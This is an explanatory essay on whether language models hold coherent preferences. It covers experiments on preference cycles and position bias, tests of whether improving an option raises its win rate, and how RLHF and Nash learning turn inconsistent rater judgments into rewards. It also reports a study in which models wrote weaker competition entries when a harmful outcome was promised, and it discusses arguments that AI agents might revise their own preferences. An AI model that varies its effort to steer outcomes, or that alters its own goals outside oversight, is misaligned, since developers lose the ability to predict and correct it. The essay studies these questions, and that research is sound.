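Larger models seem to be less noisy. GPT-4o gives its more common answer 90.3% of the time, compared with an average of 58.7% for the random answerer. The fitted utilities of more capable models also resemble each other much more closely than those of less capable models. This could mean that models adopt similar orderings as they improve. But a very noisy model's fitted utilities are mostly noise, so the small models could look different from each other even if they shared an ordering.

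### Choosing a task and then doing it

When a model chooses between a kayak and a fall in global poverty, its choice doesn't affect what it does next. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models from ten developers choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. The models range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many score close to the maximum on MMLU, so the paper measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines harder tests.

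One set of tasks consisted of 200 questions in ten categories. Most came from Quora and covered topics such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgments. The researchers wrote the questions in the last category by working backward from essays that models had produced when free to write about anything. They compared questions only within 20 separate groups of ten, each with one question from every category, so there were 2,400 triples in which a cycle could occur. The other set consisted of 180 work tasks from nine sectors of the economy, taken from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark.

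On the questions, more capable models again had fewer cycles (the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). The correlation between capability and preference strength was similar on the work tasks (0.55). Of the 15 capability correlations, 14 kept the same sign when the researchers replaced the capability index with each of six other measures.

Position bias can produce cycles in this experiment even when a model's preferences don't conflict. The researchers randomly decided which task to list first, so a model that always picks the first task picks a random winner in each pair and forms a cycle in about a quarter of triples. Some of the biases were very large. For the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first position by odds of about 257 to 1.

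Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without any model so biased toward one position that it would pick it at least 76% of the time when two tasks were equally attractive. For the questions, this left 14 models and a correlation of −0.60, which is still significant, though the rank correlation weakened to −0.43 and was no longer significant. For the work tasks, it left 13 models and a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

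However, 13 models are too few to rule out a strong trend on the work tasks. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, which includes both zero and the −0.67 found for the questions.

Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative, because intransitive choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from conflicting preferences. That is reasonable if the worry is that someone could exploit the model. But a model can stop favoring the first option without changing how it ranks the tasks, so the filtered results are more useful for finding out whether its preferences among tasks have become more consistent.

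### Making an option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes shows coherent values. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. If it prefers B to A+ and A+ to A, its preferences form a cycle.

To test this, they took outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write three better and three worse versions of each by changing a single feature. Their instructions give the example of a generator whose quality ranges from poor to excellent. They call each outcome and its six variants a ladder. They then used GPT-5.5 to check that every step up a ladder was a clear improvement, and kept 100 of 146 ladders.

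Each model compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. This gives seven win rates for each pairing of a ladder with a comparison outcome, or 3,000 sets of seven per model. A set passes if the win rate never falls as the option improves, so a single dip, even from 0.50 to 0.45, makes it fail.

The table shows the pass rates for the six models tested both with and without reasoning, and how often a statistical test found a clear trend in a model's choices as the option improved.

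| Model | Passes, no reasoning | Passes, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

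The pass rate doesn't rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 scores below GPT-5.4 Mini with or without reasoning. Ministral 3B, a small model with no reasoning mode, passes 58.2% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model more coherent than its teacher, but they don't test this. Three sizes from one family are also weak evidence about size in general.

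The pass rate is also a demanding measure. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing at each of the six steps up a ladder will pass only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the time, which is GPT-5.4 Mini's score with reasoning. The pass rate also depends on how researchers record the choices. Researchers scored the base version of GLM-4.5 directly from the probabilities it assigned to each answer, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. It passed only 10.1% of the time, although its win rates followed a rising or falling curve about as closely as those of the best models.

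In one respect the measure is too lenient, because a set also passes if its win rates don't change at all. A model that rejected every version of an option, from worst to best, would have a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate, but its average win rates are notably flat, and it shows a clear trend less often than any other model. Some of its passes may come from ignoring the improvements. (It also wrote the ladders, which might have given it an advantage.)

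Win rates can reasonably stay flat when the options differ enormously in value, because a slightly better generator shouldn't change the choice. The pass rate can't distinguish a model with firm priorities from one that ignores quality.

### How a good fit and a failed ladder can coexist

When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two versions from the same ladder, it picked the better one 99.0% of the time, so the failures are not due to confusion about which version is better. But in 59% of sets, an option's win rate against some other outcome fell at least once as the option improved.

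Random utility models have difficulty explaining this combination. Suppose a model picks the better of two versions with probability d. Call the better version A, the worse one B and the comparison outcome C. The triangle inequality for mixtures of orderings then becomes

p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1 − d.

If d is 0.99, the win rate can fall by at most one percentage point. With 20 trials, the smallest observable fall is five points. Some of the observed falls will be due to chance, and d may be lower for neighboring versions than for ladders as a whole. But if a large share of the falls are real, neither a single utility function with noise nor a mixture of several orderings can reproduce GPT-5.4's choices exactly. Wasson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about most of their sets of moral choices.

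A fall in the win rate creates a majority cycle only if the rate drops below one half. If it drops from 0.95 to 0.80, the model still usually prefers both versions to the comparison outcome. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates are close to 0 or 1, so many of the falls probably do cross one half. But the pass rate counts all falls equally, whether or not they cross it.

A utility function can predict most of a model's choices even if some of them are inconsistent, because the two outcomes in a random pair are usually far apart in the ranking. Suppose an agent ranks 500 outcomes with perfect consistency, and a researcher knows only which sixth of the ranking each outcome is in. Two random outcomes come from different sixths about 83% of the time, and the researcher predicts those choices correctly. Guessing the rest brings the total to about 92%, which is also the accuracy of the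 utility function fitted to GPT-4o's choices. So a fit that accurate could come from a rough sorting of outcomes into groups such as very good, good and middling, with no reliable order inside each group.

A ranking can predict an agent's choices well even when every option belongs to a cycle. Suppose an agent has 498 options in 166 ranked groups of three. Within each group, its choice probabilities are those of the example agent, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and between groups it always picks the option from the higher group. The 166 groups are then the only cycles among about 20 million triples, and a ranking that reverses one preference in each group still predicts the majority choice in 99.9% of pairs. Using the Bradley–Terry order A, C, B in every group would reverse twice as many preferences but only lower accuracy to 99.7%, so this measure barely distinguishes the methods for repairing cycles.

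Ladders test the close comparisons that a random sample mostly misses. They also introduce options that the original fit doesn't cover. The pairs that Mazeika and colleagues hold out are new, but each outcome in them has already appeared in about 36 other comparisons on average. The fit assigns a number to each description without using its content, so it can't predict how a model will respond to a new option such as a better kayak.

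Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether a version's position on the ladder helps predict choices in held-out comparisons. It did for about 95% of ladders. Their predictions averaged 91.8% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the positions. The models' choices therefore respond to quality, usually in an orderly way, but they reflect small improvements less reliably when the improved version is compared with something quite different.

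A language model may notice that one version of an option is better than another when it sees them side by side, but respond to some other detail of the wording when it sees only one of them. If so, its preference between two options depends partly on which features stand out in the comparison, as in Tversky's gambles. People have a similar difficulty, as the child did with the two bicycles and the pony.

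### What reasoning changes

Reasoning raises the pass rate at every size of GPT-5.4, by 33 percentage points for Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the full model. Nano with reasoning passes more often than the full GPT-5.4 without it. Reasoning raises the rate by only two points for Nemotron 3 Super and four for Claude Opus 4.6, and lowers it by nine for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The claim that reasoning matters more than size therefore depends on the GPT-5.4 family.

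It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better judgment. Reasoning made a clear trend less common in all six models. If reasoning leads a model to settle firmly on one option whatever the version, more win rates will stay at 0 or 1 all the way up the ladder, and those sets pass. Reasoning also made choices easier to predict at all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but firmer choices between topics could explain that too. Counting only the sets in which the win rate changes would help separate better judgment from firmer choices.

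Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning brings out values a model already has rather than creating new ones. They point out that the gains are smallest for topics where the models were least consistent. GPT-5.4's pass rate rises from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. But the religion figures come from a single ladder, compared with four for life and species. The pattern is also reversed across model sizes, since Nano was the least consistent and gained the most.

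Reasoning may also account for some of the trend that Wang and colleagues attribute to capability. Their six lowest-scoring models all answered without reasoning, while the six highest-scoring ones all used it, either every time or when the model judged it necessary. All six models excluded from the question results for strong position bias ran without reasoning, as did six of the seven excluded from the work tasks. On the work tasks, the average bias was about four times as large in models without reasoning as in the others. Testing each model with and without reasoning, as Ajayi and colleagues did, would show how much of the trend remains when reasoning is held constant.

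The most capable models in any of these experiments, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, and the results don't show whether the trend continues in them.

### Consistent choices and actual effort

A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked to choose, without that ranking affecting what it does at other times. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and political policies.

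The fitted utility functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. Accuracy varied little between models. The small Qwen3.5 9B averaged 93.6%, slightly more than DeepSeek V3.2. By this measure, models have little room to become more consistent as they grow.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. They promised each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without seeing the promises.

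Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Other prompts showed that the models could write better entries and that the judges could recognize them. Entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of a good performance, and 61.2% when it called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled".

The models must have taken some notice of the imaginary sponsor, because when the promised outcome was harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, which may explain the difference.

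This is consistent with the finding that large models often name their highest-utility option when asked an open question. A model that names a painting to save is still choosing between outcomes, whereas writing a better essay to bring about an outcome requires its preference to affect a different task. A utility function's good fit to a model's choices supports predictions about further choices of the same kind, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will work toward what it prefers.

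Researchers also study other kinds of consistency, such as agreement between models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Buchanan and Foster that Wang and colleagues cite, found that every model tested was averse to risk, but to very different degrees. These differences don't imply intransitivity, since two models can each have perfectly transitive preferences and still disagree about every gamble.

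*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" for the share of a model's error that comes from random variation between attempts rather than from consistent bias. An agent that always picked A over B, B over C and C over A would have cyclic preferences but no incoherence in this sense, because its choices would never vary. Incoherence could be high, however, in an agent with a single true ordering if its choices were very noisy.

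## Does AI training itself fit a utility function to inconsistent choices?

At least one common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a utility function to choices that can be inconsistent. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The scores usually come from a Bradley–Terry fit, which gives every answer a single number even if the comparisons form a cycle. The fit therefore not only describes choices but also changes how the trained model behaves. However, the preferences it makes consistent are those of the people who compared the answers.

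### From judgments to rewards

Raters see a prompt x and two answers, and pick the better one. The scoring model, called a reward model, assigns a number r(x, y) to each answer y. Developers train it to minimize

L = −Σ log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

summed over all the judgments. This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed. If the two answers have equal rewards, a judgment adds 0.69 to the loss. It adds 0.13 if the winner's reward is 2 higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Training raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's, most strongly when the current rewards favor the loser.

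Suppose raters comparing three answers choose as the example agent did, preferring A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the fitted rewards equal the scores found earlier: 0.41 for A, −0.14 for C and −0.28 for B. Raters who chose like the second, invented agent would produce the same rewards and the same trained model, even though they would disagree with the first raters about every pair.

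Cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent, just as the thesis adviser's consistent daily orderings produced one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three raters are enough. AI judges, which now do some of the rating, also produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were generally less transitive when the models it compared were closer in quality, and that the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing intransitive judgments from the data used to train AI evaluators, which would repair the preferences before fitting.

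If the judgments don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the version of the model that comes closest to them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this version minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. They also show that developers can avoid the misfit by taking all the winning answers from one source and, independently, all the losing ones from another. The resulting preferences fit the model exactly and can't contain a cycle.

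Developers often replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. In the example, each answer beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three get equal rewards, which no longer reflect the 90% preference for A over B.

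Real reward models use one neural network to score all answers, rather than a separate score for each, so changing one reward also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. They also warn that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and these near-duplicates can affect the rewards just as copies of an option affected the Bradley–Terry scores earlier. One remedy is to give answers with many close neighbors less weight in the loss.

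### How a minority loses its say

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when raters' judgments depend on "hidden context", which is anything the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is. They prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count. This extends the earlier result about win totals to disagreement between people.

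Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from the information and the other 20% gain 20. On average, users gain 3.2 points. But 80% of the judgments favor the answer without the information, so the answer that includes it gets a reward 1.39 lower. The reward would be the same if low-income students gained 2,000 points, because raters report only which answer they prefer.

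Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each rater's utility for an answer with a percentile, the share of answers that the rater likes less. This usually compresses extreme utilities. They acknowledge that this can be an advantage because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A minority doesn't always lose under this rule. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of its rivals, but Y has the highest Borda count because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favors compromise answers like this one, and that critics think it rewards blandness. The minority's influence depends partly on Z, which every rater ranks below Y, because X would come first if the raters never saw Z.

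The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 55% pretend to prefer Z to Y, the win totals become 1.10 for X, 1.00 for Z and 0.90 for Y, so the majority's favorite, X, wins.

To reveal hidden disagreement, they proposed giving each answer a range of utilities instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. The rate fell to 13.4% for a model that learned ranges and scored each answer by the low end of its range. This model judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The disagreement therefore contained useful information that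 a single score had hidden.

### From rewards to answers

In the last step, developers train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference model, usually the same model before this step. The trained model's policy π gives each answer a probability π(y). Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where the KL term is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the model's answers, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help. This means that r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer, so

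π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a prompt has only two possible answers and raters prefer the first with probability p, then

odds of giving the first answer = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

A 0.55 preference has odds of 1.22. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model's odds are also 1.22 when β is 1, but they rise to 7.4 (1.22 to the tenth power) when β is 0.1 and to 55 (the twentieth power) when β is 0.05. The table shows the corresponding probabilities for this preference, a 0.80 preference and the three-answer example.

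| β | 0.55 preference | 0.80 preference | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.48, 0.24, 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.999999 | 0.995, 0.001, 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | above 0.999999 | above 0.999, below 0.001, below 0.001 |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At those values, the trained model still samples its answers but behaves almost like the maximizing agent described earlier. When β is 0.1, it gives the Pell Grant information, the favorite of one user in five, in only about one answer in a million. In the three-answer example, the model almost always gives answer A, although raters prefer C to A 60% of the time.

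Small biases grow in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that random errors tend to average out over many judgments, while a systematic shift in those judgments can affect the reward and change the policy. If such a shift turned an even split into 52 to 48, then under the formula with β at 0.05, the model would give the favored answer 83% of the time. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in real systems.

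The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Developers can stop training early, and the reward model may make the raters' preferences look stronger or weaker than they are. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that β can partly correct a reward on the wrong scale, so a β below 1 doesn't always distort preferences.

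### Preference collapse and two corrections

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for cases in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. They attribute this mainly to the reference model. Suppose 55% of raters prefer one of two answers, but the reference model gives that answer only 10% of the time. When β is 1, the trained model will give it only 12% of the time. If the reference model almost never gives a particular answer, the trained model will almost never give it either, unless the reward is very large.

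Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided references were common. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, the model usually assigned one a far higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so longer answers are usually much less probable.

Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, the policy's entropy. Training then maximizes the average of r(y) − log π(y), and the best policy is

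π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Z.

The reference model no longer affects the result, so a 0.55 preference between two answers stays at 0.55. But the vast majority of the text a language model can produce is nonsense, and an entropy bonus rewards that too. In one experiment, the corrected model's text became barely readable. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably probable under the reference model, and kept a penalty for the rest. This reduced the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

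Slocum and colleagues later proposed a more flexible correction, Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty both keeps the model close to the reference model and encourages variety. Their method weights these effects separately, so developers can increase variety without also holding the model closer to the reference. In their experiments, the best setting lay between standard training and exact proportionality. They suggest that some disagreement among raters is random error, which favoring the majority helps to remove.

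Neither correction restores a cycle, because both start from the fitted rewards, which have already lost it. In the three-answer example, full preference matching gives the top row of the table. A then outnumbers C by 63 to 37 when we count only those two answers, although raters preferred C by 60 to 40.

### Training that keeps the cycle

In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, developers train a preference model instead of using a reward. The model takes two answers and predicts how often raters will prefer the first, and it can represent the 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 exactly. The developers then look for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's answers. This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to produce the better answer.

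In the three-answer example, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the equilibrium gives A two times in seven, B one time in seven and C four times in seven. The Kemeny ranking puts C last, but C is the most common answer here because only B usually beats it, and B is risky to give because it loses to A 90% of the time.

Nash learning helps much less with weak preferences outside a cycle. If one answer beats every rival, even with only 55% of the votes, the equilibrium always gives that answer. Munos and colleagues argue that their method can produce more diverse answers than reward-based training, according to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026). Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, support this only in part. The equilibrium mixes answers whenever none beats all the others, but they prove that no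 smooth way of turning preferences into payoffs can guarantee that the mixture matches a chosen target, such as the split among raters.

There is also an argument for Nash learning based on average utility. Halpern and colleagues describe a worst-case comparison between the best achievable average utility and what each method delivers when it sees only votes. If raters rarely pick the answer they like less, the worst-case ratio for Nash learning is at most about half that for Bradley–Terry rewards, and no method that sees only one vote per rater can guarantee much better. (Both figures leave out the penalty for leaving the reference model.)

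The usual algorithms for Nash learning add a penalty that shifts the equilibrium. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that a known algorithm reaches the original equilibrium without this penalty, provided that some equilibrium uses every answer, as it does in the example. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the game to more than two players in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash learning to diffusion models, which are often used to generate images.

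A preference model that takes two answers at a time is slow when there are many answers to compare. The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead gives each answer a list of numbers and calculates preferences from those lists. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a clock face, and it beats any answer less than half a turn clockwise from it. Answers at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form a cycle. No fourth answer can beat all three, because at least one of them will always be half a turn or more clockwise from it.

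Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer lists ease this problem but don't remove it. Their own model adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic part, much as HodgeRank splits preferences into scores and a cyclic component. An answer with a high enough reward can then beat every member of a cycle.

The table shows the average accuracy of the three kinds of model on RewardBench 2, a test that mostly involves picking the best of four answers. For each model that includes a cyclic part, the table uses the better of two versions.

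| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Reward plus cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The gains are small, and some may be due to chance. Removing one supposedly useful constraint from a version of the combined model raised its score on Llama-3.1-8B to 71.3%, higher than any in the table. Representing cycles correctly also does little to improve a model's score on a test of picking the best answer. Huang and colleagues' experiments with artificial cycles are better evidence that the model can learn them, but they don't show how common cycles are in real judgments.

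Their method for training the language model itself is designed to keep cycles, but it starts with the cyclic part switched off and the reward at double strength, then gradually moves both toward normal. By their formula, the cyclic part was at only 42% strength in the third and last round. On one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, this schedule had a win rate of 44.75%, compared with 43.00% when both parts stayed at normal strength throughout.

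### Whose preferences become consistent?

All these methods fit the raters' preferences. The language model's earlier tendencies enter only through the reference probabilities, which the formula multiplies by a function of the reward. If the model previously chose in a cycle when asked to compare options, the loss does not include that cycle.

The trained model could also keep choosing in cycles. Its probabilities of answering A, B or C to an open question always put the three in some order, but "Is A better than C?" is a different prompt. A model could answer A to the open question 99.5% of the time and still pick C when asked to compare the two. Halpern and colleagues make a related point, that a policy need not inherit the good properties of the reward used to train it.

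Rewards and fitted utilities also measure different things. A reward reflects how much raters like an answer, while the utilities that researchers fit to language models' choices rank outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. A reward model could score a clear answer about kayaks highly whether or not the language model would choose a kayak over another outcome.

Training would come closer to repairing a model's own preferences if the model supplied the judgments itself. Suppose a model compared its own answers and produced the example's cycle. Training with a Bradley–Terry reward and a small β would teach it to give answer A almost every time, while Nash learning from the same judgments would teach it to give C most often. The answer the model favored would therefore depend on which method the developers chose.

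## Does any of these fits predict how an agent repairs its own preferences?

A fitted utility function predicts repair only if the preferences it reverses are the ones the agent later gives up. The scaling studies can't show whether this happens, because they compare different models. GPT-4o has fewer preference cycles than small models, but it didn't start with their preferences and then revise them.

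The nearest evidence comes from experiments that show people their own inconsistent choices. People remove most of their cycles when they get the chance, but the experiments provide little evidence about which preference they give up. The fitting methods differ in which preference they give up, so an experiment better designed to measure this could distinguish between them.

### Why an agent might remove its own cycles

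A money pump can take money from an agent with cyclic preferences, which seems to give the agent a reason to change them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways this pressure could act on AI systems. A system could revise its own preferences, its developers could make it more consistent, or more consistent systems could outcompete it. (The third way replaces an inconsistent agent without repairing it.)

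One of her examples is an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The bot upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Perhaps the bot just likes agreeing to offers, in which case it has nothing to repair. Grace replies that the pressure to repair preferences depends on what produces the behavior. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Choice probabilities describe only what an agent does, so they may not show whether it is content or has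 conflicting preferences.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for the pressure to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a risk of loss large enough to be a priority, respond to that risk by becoming more consistent, and be able to alter its own preferences. AI Impacts says the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that people have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox.

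The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Grace finds it unclear whether an inconsistent agent should want to reform by its own standards, although she guesses that such agents often do. After one round of the money pump, the example agent has option A again and less money, but it made three swaps to get there and considered each one worth more than the price. Its preferences therefore support calling the round a loss and also calling it a gain, and it is unclear why the agent should favor the first verdict.

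An inconsistency can also spread to other preferences. If an agent will swap an apple for $1 in either direction, and will do the same at $2, it is implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2. If it repeats the trades, it is implicitly indifferent between any two sums of money. By those preferences, becoming more consistent is no better than becoming less consistent.

One reply is that some preferences are firmer than others. The example agent presumably prefers A to A with $60 less in almost every trial. Adding that preference to the three swaps makes a cycle of four. If the small payments hardly affect the swaps, the choice probabilities are about 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 and 1. An agent that gives up its weakest preference will keep its preference for more money and stop swapping A for C. But this again assumes that firm preferences should take priority over weak ones.

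### What each method predicts

Grace guesses that reformed agents mostly end up close to where they started. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. The fitting methods all make a similar assumption, since each searches for consistent preferences near the original ones, but they measure nearness differently and so predict different repairs.

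The simplest change is sharpening, which multiplies every log-odds by the same factor. If an agent has a single ordering and picks the better option 55% of the time in every pair, its choices among three options form a cycle 25% of the time. Sharpening by a factor of five raises the 55% to 73% and lowers the cycle rate to 20%. A factor of 20 lowers the cycle rate to under 2%. So an agent can lose nearly all its cycles without changing the direction of any preference.

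But sharpening makes the example agent more intransitive. Its preference for C over A rises from 0.60 to 0.88, and its other two preferences come close to certainty. If it chooses once from each pair, the three choices now form a cycle 87% of the time, up from 39%. Sharpening repairs only agents whose majority preferences are already transitive.

Kemeny's rule predicts that the agent will reverse its preference for C over A, the weakest in the cycle. Least squares on log-odds predicts that the agent will reverse every preference weaker than the cycle's mean log-odds, which corresponds to a choice probability of 0.76. Those preferences are C over A and B over C.

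The last possibility is that the agent switches between several orderings and eventually settles on one. No mixture of orderings exactly reproduces the example agent's choices. The closest mixture, measured by squared error in the three probabilities, follows A, B, C about 47% of the time, C, A, B about 37% and B, C, A about 17%. If the agent settles on the most common ordering, the result matches Kemeny's. If it settles on the least common one, it gives up its 90% preference for A over B, which none of the other methods predicts.

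| Type of change | p(A over B), now 0.90 | p(B over C), now 0.70 | p(C over A), now 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening by a factor of five | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Kemeny | above 0.50 | above 0.50 | below 0.50 |
| Least squares | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Takeover by A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Takeover by C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takeover by B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent's choice between B and C is the most informative, because it distinguishes Kemeny's rule from least squares if the agent comes to prefer A to C. An agent might also adopt the least-squares order and then strengthen its preferences, so a researcher should check the directions of the preferences separately from their strengths.

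Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs predict the same repair for a single three-way cycle, but different repairs for the earlier agent with four options. The table shows the three preferences on which the methods differ.

| Preference | Choice probability | Kemeny | Ranked pairs | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.75 | reversed | kept | reversed |
| C over A | 0.65 | kept | reversed | reversed |
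| D over A | 0.65 | kept | reversed | reversed |

Would pressure from losses favor one of these repairs? Imagine an agent that doesn't think about its preferences at all and simply learns from losing money. A trader offers the example agent the three swaps in turn, repeats each offer until the agent accepts, and makes $60 per round. A round takes an average of

1/0.60 + 1/0.70 + 1/0.90 = 4.2 offers,

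so the agent loses about $14 per offer. Now let the agent lower the log-odds of each preference in proportion to how much that reduces its losses. If r is the number of rounds per offer and o is the odds of a preference, a small change in the log-odds changes r at the rate r²/o. A step of that size in the log-odds lowers the odds themselves by o × r²/o = r². This is the same for all three preferences, so their odds fall together.

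The odds start at 1.5 for C over A, 2.33 for B over C and 9 for A over B. Once each has fallen by 0.5, the agent is equally likely to choose C or A, but it still chooses B over C with probability 0.65 and A over B with probability 0.89. The cycle therefore breaks between C and A, as Kemeny's rule predicts, though the agent still loses money whenever it happens to accept all three swaps. If it keeps learning, the odds of C over A approach zero and those of B over C approach 0.83. The agent then slightly prefers C to B, which gives the least-squares order. In this toy model, which fit predicts the repair correctly depends on when the agent stops learning.

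### How to test the predictions on one agent

A test needs an agent that researchers can measure before and after it becomes more consistent. Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, so researchers could compare an early checkpoint with a late one. They could also compare a model's answers with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues collected data of this second kind, but they compared overall pass rates rather than using one set of answers to predict the other.

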